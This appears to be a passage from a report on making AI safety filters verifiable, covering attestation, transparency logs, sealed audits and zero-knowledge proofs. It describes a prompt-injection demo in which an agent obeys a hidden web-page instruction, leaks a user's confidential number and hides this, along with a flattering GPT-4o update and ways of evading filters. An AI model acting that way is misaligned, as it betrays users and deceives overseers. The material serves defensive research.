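The same tests also provide some of the best evidence against secrecy. OpenAI gave the Institute unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off its system for banning accounts. The Institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have this access and would find some of the failures much harder to discover. Honest outsiders would have the same difficulty, so without this access some of the failures might have stayed in place until an attacker found them.

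Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports a similar experience. The company gave government testers its design documents, lists of known vulnerabilities and its classifiers' live scores. One of the testers' findings led Anthropic to rebuild its safeguard architecture, because a patch would have dealt with only one attack. Both accounts come from companies with an interest in presenting their safeguards well, but the UK AI Security Institute has confirmed that non-public tools and safeguard details helped its evaluations.

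Researchers weighed the risks and benefits differently when OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. David Krueger of the Mila institute told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s new safety tools*, that publishing such models can help attackers as well as defenders. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected problems in the short term but stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought that determined attackers would succeed anyway, and mentioned a method that had got past the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. Trager thought open filters were useful for stopping less determined people. That argument suits a library help desk better than a service that could help someone build a weapon, where a single determined person may do most of the damage.

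Libraries also worry about harmless messages that the filter blocks, whereas attackers look for harmful ones that it misses. The list of wrongly blocked history questions that the pupil's librarian wants would give an attacker very little. Of the things librarians asked for in the Ex Libris case, only the list of blocked terms would be much use to someone trying to evade the filter. Researchers who want to measure a filter in a neglected language need far more, preferably a copy they can run thousands of times. The security argument is strongest against that kind of access, and much weaker against telling a reader which rule blocked a question.

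### Misuse across many customers

Suppose each library reviews an account after five blocked messages in a week. Someone with accounts at twelve libraries sends four harmful requests to each. No library reviews the account, but a provider that sees all twelve would count 48 requests.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for monitoring over time. It argues that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days, which many customers, especially in regulated industries, found hard to accept.

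Under the compromise that Anthropic announced in September 2026, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search those records for signs of serious misuse, and the customer's staff review whatever the systems flag. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that the more than 100 customers who advised on the design were a self-selected group of large buyers. A library network might have asked for something different, such as a way to keep readers' questions out of the search.

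This arrangement also shows that the argument for monitoring depends little on secrecy. The provider needs the records, or at least a way to search them, but it could publish the filter that screens individual messages and still look for patterns across accounts. Customers cannot check what the search misses under Anthropic's scheme, because they receive only the flags. Anthropic also does not specify whether its systems compare one customer's records with another's, which they would need to do to catch the person with twelve library accounts.

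Central monitoring covers only the people who stay on the monitored service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access to models without offering a governed alternative pushes people towards unmonitored use. It cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The argument concerns whole models, and a survey about workplace bans is weak evidence about filters. Still, a pupil who keeps getting unexplained apologies from the help desk can easily open another chatbot, where neither the library nor its provider sees the conversation.

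### Repair from the centre

A provider that runs a filter centrally can replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI reports that after US government testers found a way to take over parts of a ChatGPT Agent session, it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two other OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because it had no control over the existing copies.

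The contrast is less sharp for a filter. When a developer corrects an open-weight chatbot, a person who wants to misuse it can keep using the old version. A reader who wants to get past a library's filter can't do that, because the library decides which version runs. A correction to a published filter therefore protects every library that installs it. But some libraries will install it late or never, and attackers can study the old version to find out what was wrong with it. If the provider also hosts the filter, it avoids late installations, but attackers still have the old version to study.

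Central control also does not guarantee a quick repair. Librarians reported the blocked searches in the Ex Libris assistant in March 2025, and published accounts confirm a change to the filter settings only by that September. In the OpenAI case, government experts reported a security hole directly to the company that could close it, whereas the librarians were complaining about the blocking of harmless searches to a vendor that attributed the fault to its supplier.

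### Trade secrets

The commercial argument is that companies will invest less in safety mechanisms if competitors can copy them. Hall and colleagues recall that software companies long used the same argument against openness in computer security. Openness spread anyway, and it does not appear to have seriously harmed the industry. Publishing a mechanism can also help a company compete. Nolan reports suspicions that OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard partly to win business customers from Anthropic, whose models had a reputation for stronger guardrails. In the same article, the computer scientist John Thickstun warns that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, one company's view of safety may crowd out others.

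The claim to secrecy is strongest for training data. The provider may not have the right to publish examples licensed from another company, and publishing examples from users' conversations raises privacy problems. The claim is weakest for the rule the filter enforces, since customers and their readers are subject to it. Providers can also make this claim to outside auditors by asking them to redact their reports.

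### Partial and delayed publication

A provider could publish its rules and error rates but keep its thresholds secret. Hall and colleagues describe the reasoning for this, which is that people start to game a measure once they know it decides an outcome. They add that analysing a system without its measures gives a significantly incomplete picture. Under this policy, a library could compare the published error rates with its own tests, if its contract allowed testing. It could not tell whether the provider had changed the threshold since measuring the rates, or whether the provider set a stricter one for libraries than for banks. The published figures also need to be detailed enough to use. Anthropic has announced that a classifier it developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration distinguishes worrying from harmless nuclear conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary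 testing. Readers cannot tell from that figure alone whether the other 4% were missed threats or harmless conversations flagged as worrying.

When someone finds a software fault, the established practice is to tell the company privately and make the details public only after the company has had time to fix it. Apple also delays publishing the server software behind its cloud AI service. A filter provider could similarly publish each version of its filter when it retires that version. The delay would protect a learned filter less than it protects other software, because the new version may share many of the old one's weaknesses. The library would also find out what blocked its pupil only after the provider had replaced that version, and it still couldn't inspect the current one.

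Casper, O'Brien and colleagues discuss delaying the release of a model's weights. The developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses and can still change the safeguards before releasing the weights permanently. Until then, outsiders can check only what the partial access lets them try.

A third policy is to show the mechanism to vetted readers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with government testers. This can uncover serious faults at little risk, but everyone else has to trust the readers and the provider's account of what they found. The readers may also overlook faults that matter to other people. The published accounts of those tests cover harmful content that got through, not harmless questions that the filters blocked. A library would learn nothing from them about its history searches unless one of the vetted readers cared about such searches.

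Finally, a library could run an open filter on its own computers and send whatever passes to a provider that applies a closed one. Suppose each filter misses 20% of harmful messages. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2), but if they miss the same messages, 20% do. Attacks that work on one model sometimes work on another, so the figure for deliberate attacks probably lies in between. The library still couldn't check the closed filter's reasons, but its own log would help it tell which layer had acted. If the log shows that the pupil's question passed the open filter and an apology came back anyway, the fault lies somewhere on the provider's side.

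## Proving that the published software is what ran

Even if a provider publishes its filter, the libraries cannot tell from their own copy what runs on the provider's servers. Comparing the verdicts of the two would expose a crude substitution, but it would help much less against a small change, such as a slightly lower threshold, because the two would still agree on almost every message.

Some processors can supply more direct evidence. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprints and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". Remote attestation is a signed statement from a TEE that identifies the software inside it.

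### What the hardware signs and what the user checks

Attestation relies on two standard tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given text, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

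*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a public program f that takes an input x and produces an output r. In the library network, f would be the filter and the code around it, x the pupil's question, and r the help desk's reply.

1. The provider starts f inside the TEE. As f loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement m.
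2. The question x arrives, and f produces the reply r.
3. f computes another hash, d = Hash(x, r), and passes it to the TEE.
4. The TEE puts m and d into one document and signs it with a key that the provider cannot read.
5. The user receives the reply and the signed document.

The user, or more realistically a program on the user's side, then checks that:

- the signature is valid, and a chain of certificates links the signing key to the maker of the platform, such as Intel or Amazon;
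- m equals the measurement the user expects for the published f;
- hashing the question and the reply gives d.

If the provider forges the document, the signature check fails. If it loads a different program, the measurement m changes, and if it alters the reply after filtering, the hash d no longer matches. But the TEE signs whatever value of d the program passes to it, so the user can rely on d only after confirming from m that the program is f, and from f's source code that f hashes the real question and reply.

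How much the proof covers depends on what the designers put inside f. If the threshold is in a settings file outside f, the provider can change it without changing m. Jin and colleagues therefore bundle the filter with its configuration. They also allow a shorter version in which d covers only the reply. That would be a poor choice for the help desk, because every blocked reader gets the same apology and one signed document would match every one of those replies.

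### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail, a working system to address developers who advertise a guardrail (a filter or similar check) on an online AI agent and then skip or misconfigure it. Developers may have good reason to keep the agent secret, since its instructions may be the whole product, so the system lets users check the guardrail without seeing the agent. The published program f, which contains the guardrail, loads first, and the hardware measures it. The program then loads the private agent as a secret input, and everything that goes into or out of the agent has to pass through f.

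The tests ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that used GPT-5.1 as its language model, in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. In a demonstration, the agent answered messages on Telegram, and people in the chat could ask it for the signed document. The team tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is an earlier, smaller relative of Llama Guard 4, and Loki picks out the factual claims in a reply and checks them by web search.

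The team simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the reply in another 100. Every change made verification fail. Hashes and signatures rule out exactly these attacks, so the result mainly confirms that the team had connected the parts correctly. It is weak evidence of security against an attacker who looks for a vulnerability in f or in Amazon's platform.

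Running inside the TEE made everything slower, largely because of the extra encryption and the network proxies that traffic has to pass through.

| Step | Ordinary server | Inside the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Agent's reply in the same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Agent's reply in the same test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

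Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. A reader whose question went through Llama Guard 3 would wait about a second longer in total. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent, but this comes to only about $140 a month.

Those prices exclude the guard model, because it did not run on that machine. The experiment sent all model calls, including those to Llama Guard 3, over the internet to outside services. The measured program specified which service to call and how, so a user who verified the document knew that f had sent the text to a company offering Llama Guard 3 and had acted on the answer. The user still did not know whether that company was running the real Llama Guard 3, which is the libraries' original problem with a different firm. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide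 whether to trust the service. A more complete version would also run the guard model in a TEE. NVIDIA's H100 chip has a mode for this, though a machine with an H100 costs far more to rent.

### A valid proof of a wrong verdict

In the same tests, Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe messages (recall 0.54), and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were harmless (precision 0.59). Each of these mistakes could have come with a valid attestation. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

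If the apology sent in reply to the pupil's question arrives with a valid document, the library knows that the published filter, with its published settings, processed that question and produced that reply. Staff can then reproduce the block on their own copy and dispute the rule or the weights, without first having to argue with a vendor about whose filter it was and which version was running. The librarians who complained about the Ex Libris assistant never reached the point of disputing a rule or weights.

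The guardrail has to be public for the proof to work, so a dishonest developer can test misleading replies against a private copy until some get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof alongside false advice. The developer could also look for a vulnerability in f. The hardware measures f before the private agent loads, so an agent that can run commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail afterwards without changing m. As a remedy, Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only written instructions, and no executable code.

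They also expect that most people who chat with an agent will never examine a guardrail and will rely on a community of researchers to establish which guardrails are good. Without such a community, a developer could attach a valid proof to a guardrail that catches almost nothing.

### From source code to measurement

Checking m requires knowing what it should be. People read source code, but the hardware measures the binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler makes from the source. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different binaries, because the compiler includes the date, a folder name or a different version of some library. The hashes then differ completely, and nobody can tell from a mismatch whether the provider cheated or just compiled the same source on a different date.

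A reproducible build compiles published source code so that anyone who repeats the process gets exactly the same binary. The provider fixes the compiler version and everything else that could affect the result, and publishes those details with the source. A programmer working for the libraries can then read the code, compile it, hash the binary and compare the hash with m. Without a reproducible build, the programmer has to trust the provider's claim that the binary came from the published source, or examine the binary directly, which is slow and requires specialists.

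A guard model's weights don't need to be compiled, so a hash of the downloaded file is enough for the libraries to establish that the provider is running exactly the published weights of Llama Guard 4.

Google uses reproducible builds in a system that collects statistics on how people use generative AI. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how phones encrypt their data and attach a policy listing the programs allowed to process it. A key service, itself inside a TEE, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. Anyone can rebuild the key service and the processing programs from open-source code. A safety filter provider could use the same chain of evidence, though Google's system is not a safety filter.

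Cheu and colleagues state that outsiders still cannot verify that the key service erases old keys after a set time, as promised, which would make the data unreadable. A TEE has no fully trustworthy clock of its own, so the service relies on the time reported by the operator's machines, with checks that give the operator a reason to report it accurately. A filter provider that promised to delete readers' messages after thirty days would have the same difficulty proving that it had done so.

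### Logs of approved versions

A provider that updates its filter every week produces a new measurement each time. The libraries need a current list of acceptable measurements, and they need to know that the provider has not made a special version just for them. A transparency log can hold this list. It is a public, append-only record in which later changes can be detected. The provider enters the measurement of each release in the log, and the user's software will not connect to a server whose measurement is not there.

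Most such logs use a Merkle tree. In a log with eight entries, the operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then hashes these in pairs to get h12 = Hash(h1, h2), h34, h56 and h78. Hashing those in pairs gives h1234 and h5678, and hashing these two together gives the root. The operator signs and publishes the root, which would change if any entry changed.

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends the user an inclusion proof consisting of h4, h12 and h5678. The user hashes the entry to get h3 and works upwards:

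- h34 = Hash(h3, h4)
- h1234 = Hash(h12, h34)
- root = Hash(h1234, h5678)

If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. The proof needs three hashes because the log has 8 = 2³ entries. A log with about a million entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A phone can check that proof without downloading the log.

The operator must also be unable to rewrite old entries, so the library checks for changes using a consistency proof. Suppose the library saved the root, h1234, when the log had only four entries. Once the log has grown to eight, the operator sends h5678, and the library checks that Hash(h1234, h5678) gives the new root. If the operator has altered the second entry in the meantime, the result won't match the new root.

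None of this stops an operator from keeping two logs and showing one to the researchers and the other to the library, which is called a split view. The eighth entry in the researchers' log is the filter they examined, while the eighth entry in the library's log is a version that also copies readers' questions to a file. Both logs have valid roots and proofs, and each is consistent with its own past, so neither the researchers nor the library can detect this alone. A related trick is a rollback, in which the operator presents an old but genuine state of the log as the current one.

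The two roots differ, so the researchers and the library will discover the deception as soon as they compare them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) names two ways to arrange this. Readers can compare the roots they see, or independent witnesses can monitor the log. A root is 64 characters long when written out, so a consortium of libraries could compare roots by e-mail. Alternatively, the log can run inside a TEE, where the operator cannot tamper with its current state, but then readers have to trust another piece of hardware.

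### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses these techniques in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes how a device verifies the server's attestation and confirms that the server's measurement is in an append-only log before releasing the key to a request. Apple publishes the software images that its production servers run. It also offers a Virtual Research Environment, which runs a slightly modified copy of the server software on a researcher's own Apple computer. Researchers can attach debugging tools there, change security settings and add their own programs, none of which they can do on the production servers.

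However, Husain and Nguyen write that Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered Apple's client software and reported that nobody can match the published source code to the shipped binaries, because Apple does not provide reproducible builds. Outsiders can still study the binaries, but these lack the symbols (names of functions and variables) that would make them easier to follow, and the public has only limited access to the AI models. Apple also reserves the right, in certain circumstances, to publish some binaries up to 90 days late. During that delay, an iPhone can confirm that a server's measurement is in the log, but outsiders cannot examine the program it belongs to, so a two-month fault could begin and end before they had a chance to find it.

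In June 2026 Apple announced that it would extend the service to Google's cloud, using TEEs from Intel and NVIDIA and Google's Titan security hardware. A single company would find it harder to compromise such a machine in secret. But users have to trust the firmware and supply chains of more companies, and Apple alone still decides which software its devices accept.

### Two approved programs, one hidden copy

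Husain and Nguyen asked what an approved program could do without anyone noticing. Their example was a new Apple service that certifies photographs. An iPhone uploads the raw image to a server in Private Cloud Compute. The server has to decrypt the image to check the sensor's signature, convert the image to a JPEG and obtain a final signature for it.

They ran their experiment on a testbed rather than Apple's system, with an ordinary signing key in place of the hardware and a small Merkle tree in place of Apple's log. They wrote two server programs. One resized and re-encoded each photograph, returned it and kept nothing. The other returned the same JPEG, but in the background it also used the photograph to train a small neural network for one step and saved part of the result.

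Training adjusts each number in a network according to a value called its gradient. A neuron in the first layer multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias. For a single picture, the gradient of each weight equals the gradient of the bias times the value of the pixel. Anyone who has both gradients can therefore recover the pixel by division:

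pixel value = gradient of its weight ÷ gradient of the bias.

If the bias has a gradient of 0.5 and three weights have gradients of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.25, dividing each weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the original pixel values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The gradient file is therefore in effect a copy of the picture, even though it looks like a by-product of training.

Across 27 photographs, both programs passed the attestation and log checks and returned byte-for-byte identical images. Their median response times differed by at most 2.1 milliseconds. The client rejected the second program when the researchers removed it from the log, so the checks were working. The saved gradients, about 48 kilobytes each, were enough to reconstruct a 64 by 64 pixel version of every photograph almost perfectly. Larger gradients reproduced larger versions.

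Husain and Nguyen put both programs on the approved list themselves, so the experiment assumes much of its conclusion. In a real system, a reviewer might have read the second program and objected. They do not suggest that Apple trains on customers' photographs. Their log never grew, so they did not model split views. Haldar, Chandra and Franz made the underlying point in 2004, when they argued that attestation certifies which program is running, and that people infer its behaviour from their trust in whoever wrote it. The experiment adds a measure of how little there is to notice from outside. It also makes the 90-day delay and the missing reproducible builds look more serious, because reading the program is the only check in this design that could have caught the copying.

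The same could happen with a library's filter. Two versions might give the same verdict on every test message while one of them keeps the readers' questions. The libraries could protect themselves by accepting only measurements that their own reviewer has approved, rather than every measurement in the log. The help desk would then stop working after each update until the reviewer had finished. Husain and Nguyen recommend making the reviewer's job easier by denying the program any permanent storage or outgoing connection it does not need, and having independent reviewers check those permissions.

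### Recording every disclosure

A filter or an agent often has a legitimate reason to send data out. The help desk may need to search an external catalogue, and a safety monitor has to be able to raise an alarm. Shiina and colleagues designed CORDE for such cases. It requires a user's data, and anything derived from it, to stay inside the TEE unless the system has first declared the disclosure in a log that the user can read. Each declaration records the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason. The AI service sends the declaration to the log, which runs in a separate TEE, and releases the data only after receiving confirmation that the declaration has been stored.

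In a demonstration of CORDE, a user gives an agent a confidential reference number and asks it not to share the number. Later the user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the reference number to another address without telling the user. The agent obeys and replies with only the opening hours. CORDE does not prevent the leak, but the declaration contains the full outgoing address, including the number, so the user can find out what happened. The provider can then have a second agent investigate inside the TEE and receive a report that omits the number.

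A provider might try to record declarations in one log and show the user a different one. CORDE ties each copy of the AI service to a single log, identified by a public key that the user checks before sending anything. The log numbers each user's declarations and signs the latest number, so a user who receives only four declarations when the signed number is five knows that one is missing.

Shiina and colleagues ran 723 multi-step tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use many apps, with and without declarations. The average task took 154.34 seconds with declarations and 153.66 without, an increase of 0.44%. That percentage is small partly because the tasks are long. One declaration took 43 milliseconds, which would be nearly 2% of a help desk reply that takes two and a half seconds, though a reader still wouldn't notice the delay. The log correctly recorded all 13,402 outgoing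 requests. The agent succeeded in only 13% of tasks with or without declarations, which reflects the model they used.

The rule is useful for a safety mechanism because an alarm about a user is itself a disclosure. If the library's filter reported a reader to the provider, the reader could see exactly what it had sent and why. The copying program in the photograph experiment would also have broken the rule by saving its gradients to a disk outside the TEE, where the provider could read them. But users can be confident that a program follows the rule only if somebody has reviewed the program. An automatic checker covers part of the code, and users have to trust the rest, including the software that runs the language model. CORDE is also a prototype, and its log helps only people who read it.

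### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI has begun to offer business customers a system with a related aim, called Private Safety Processing. Under OpenAI's zero data retention terms, the company does not keep eligible customers' prompts or the model's responses, which makes it hard to spot misuse spread over many conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced the system to look for such misuse without giving the company's staff access to the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with the 30-day retention that Anthropic then required.

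Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or, in an option still in development when the system was announced, on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems review related interactions together. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert. Customers can share the conversation if they want to appeal. The one exception is apparent child sexual abuse material, which US law requires OpenAI to report, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

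As the customer, the library network could check each alert against its own records to see whether the system had misjudged a reader. As with Anthropic's scheme, the alerts would not show what the system missed. OpenAI also did not explain in the announcement how a customer could confirm that only the category and severity leave the system. It promised a technical white paper and published one on 22 September 2026, the month the rollout began, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report.

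Shiina and colleagues, who cite the white paper, describe a system that can send out only predefined signals of limited size in each review. They consider the total amount sent over many reviews an open issue. If each review sends one signal with 16 possible values, or 4 bits, then 1,000 reviews could send up to 4,000 bits, enough for 500 characters of text. A limit on each signal therefore does not by itself prevent OpenAI from smuggling text out, though nobody has suggested that it would.

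Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that remote attestation and related tools can give safety guardrails auditable guarantees that a written policy cannot. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. On 25 November 2026 OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. The system runs the model itself in what the company calls "attested confidential environments" (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). As of the next day, OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*).

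### Who can check, and whom they still have to trust

| System | Who can check it | Whom they still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Any user with the published code | Amazon and, in the tests, the company hosting the guard model |
| Google's analytics system | Devices automatically; any outsider who rebuilds the code | The chip maker, and its independence from Google |
| Private Cloud Compute | Devices automatically; researchers who study the binaries | Apple, plus Intel, NVIDIA and Google for servers in Google's cloud |
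| CORDE | Users, if someone competent has reviewed the code | The chip makers, the login system and the unchecked software |
| Private Safety Processing, as announced in August 2026 | Customers, for the alerts they receive | OpenAI, for what its systems review and send |

The hardware maker appears in some form in every row that involves attestation, because its key signs the statement. A maker that misused the key, or anyone who obtained a leaked copy, could sign valid attestations for software that never ran. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the provider do not collude, which is plausible when Intel or AMD makes the chip and Google runs the service. The assumption is harder to apply when one company does both. Apple designs the chips for its own servers, writes the software and approves each release. Amazon both runs its customers' machines and measures what is on them,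 so an attestation from Nitro Enclaves would be poor evidence about a filter that Amazon supplied.

Cloud operators can still switch off a TEE they cannot open, and they may learn something from how long a computation takes or how large an encrypted message is. Google's system does not protect against such side channels, and Shiina and colleagues exclude some of them from CORDE's guarantees. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also lists outside network operators and the providers' abuse-monitoring systems among the parties users must trust. Abuse monitoring is itself a safety mechanism, so a private AI service may depend on a part that its users also need to check.

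Users also depend on the software that does the checking. An iPhone verifies Apple's servers with code that Apple wrote. A reader at the help desk would use a web page from the library or the provider, and either could make the page display a green tick without verifying anything. The IT staff could check on readers' behalf by running their own program between the help desk and the provider and having it refuse any reply without a valid document. Each check takes only 5 milliseconds of computing, so the main expense is paying somebody to read each new version of the filter before the library accepts its measurement.

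## Checking a mechanism that stays secret

Attestation helps less when nobody outside the provider can read the filter. The hardware still signs a measurement of the secret program, but the libraries have nothing on file to compare it with. The libraries can still gather evidence about the filter if the provider first commits to a specific one.

### Committing to a filter

A cryptographic commitment does this. The provider takes the filter's weights w, its threshold t and a long random number r, computes

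c = Hash(w, t, r),

and publishes c. The commitment is binding, because nobody knows a practical way to find a different filter that gives the same c. It is also hiding, because c reveals nothing useful about the filter. The random number is there for the second property. If the provider published a hash of the threshold alone, and the threshold had two decimals, anyone could hash all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

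The provider has to publish the commitment c before it learns the test questions. If the libraries announced their 1,000 labelled messages first, the provider could tune a filter to those messages, commit to that filter and pass. Once c is in a public log, the provider must take the test with the filter it committed to. When it updates the filter, it needs a new commitment and a new test.

Opening a commitment means revealing w, t and r, which gives the secret away. The provider can instead let sealed hardware compare the hashes and run the test, or prove mathematically that it used the committed filter.

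### An audit inside sealed hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, take the hardware route. Their design suits two parties who distrust each other. In the library case, the provider will not hand over its weights. The libraries' auditor will not hand over the test messages, since the provider could train on them. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the test data.
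2. A TEE starts from a public software image, creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes an attestation that includes the public key.
3. The provider checks the attestation, encrypts the model with that key and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the code and the data.
4. The TEE decrypts both uploads, hashes them and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps the uploaded code from interfering with the rest. The test produces a single aggregate result.
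5. The TEE signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, code and data to the result. The result and the statement go into a transparency log, and the TEE shuts down.
6. To serve users, the provider loads the model into a fresh TEE. This one fetches the statement from the log, hashes the model and stops if the hashes differ.
7. The user checks the new TEE's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

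The log entry for the library's filter might list a hash of the filter, a hash of the test, and the result, "recall 80%, false-positive rate 4%". After the usual attestation checks, a program at the library would confirm that the filter's hash matched the one listed with that result. If a reply turns out badly, the library can show the signed statement to a regulator.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversation. The compressed model got 51.4% of the knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU). It produced toxic replies in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the 16-bit version.

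Running a model this way was slow and expensive. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second and the GPU 202. By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. They give the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that figure matches the overhead of an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect hardware that combines a GPU with a TEE to reduce the overhead to perhaps 5 times. A one-off test is affordable even at the higher price. If each of the libraries' 1,000 messages took 500 tokens, the audit would cost about $29 and take three days.

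The compression matters more than the price. The design lets a provider audit a compressed model and serve the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. That statement does not show that the two models behave alike, and a small shift in scores could move many borderline history questions across a filter's threshold. The libraries would do better to insist on an audit result for the model their readers use.

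Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the weights and the test data.

The same technique can cover single decisions. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a funding agency that hides its model and scoring rubric so that applicants cannot tailor proposals to them. Each evaluation produces a signed record containing the time, the output, the measurement of the model and rubric, and hashes of the original proposal and the cleaned-up text the model read. An appeal board could use the record to confirm that the agency applied its declared rubric to an unaltered proposal. A similar record for the pupil's blocked question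 would show whether the usual filter had stopped it under the usual rule. It would not show whether the rule or the verdict was good, a limit Bicakci also notes for the grant scores.

### Proofs without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that someone did a computation correctly, while revealing nothing else about its secret inputs. For a filter f, a question x and a verdict y, the provider proves this statement:

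there are w, t and r such that Hash(w, t, r) = c and f(w, t, x) = y.

The library knows c, x and y and receives the proof. It never sees w, t or r.

To let the library check the proof without repeating the computation, the provider encodes every step in polynomials and commits to them. Two different polynomials of degree d or less can agree at no more than d points, so if a false claim corresponds to the wrong polynomial, a check at one random point will almost certainly expose it. With a degree of a million and 2¹²⁴ possible points, the wrong polynomial would pass less than once in 10³¹ attempts. In practice, both sides derive the random point by hashing what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later. Random masks on the revealed values keep the weights hidden.

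These proofs used to be far too slow for large models, and in April 2026 Bicakci still considered them prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. That changed in November, when Anthropic and academic and industry partners released FlashProve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. In the same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a prover for models of around 30 billion parameters. For comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter model.

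| System | Model | Proving time on GPU | Checking time on CPU | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one inference | 2.4 s | 0.18 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 17 s | 18.8 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | 141 MB |

The times are not directly comparable because the hardware and the texts differ. Without a GPU, proofs are slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) needed 104 seconds on 32 processor threads to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Small, a model far smaller than most guard models.

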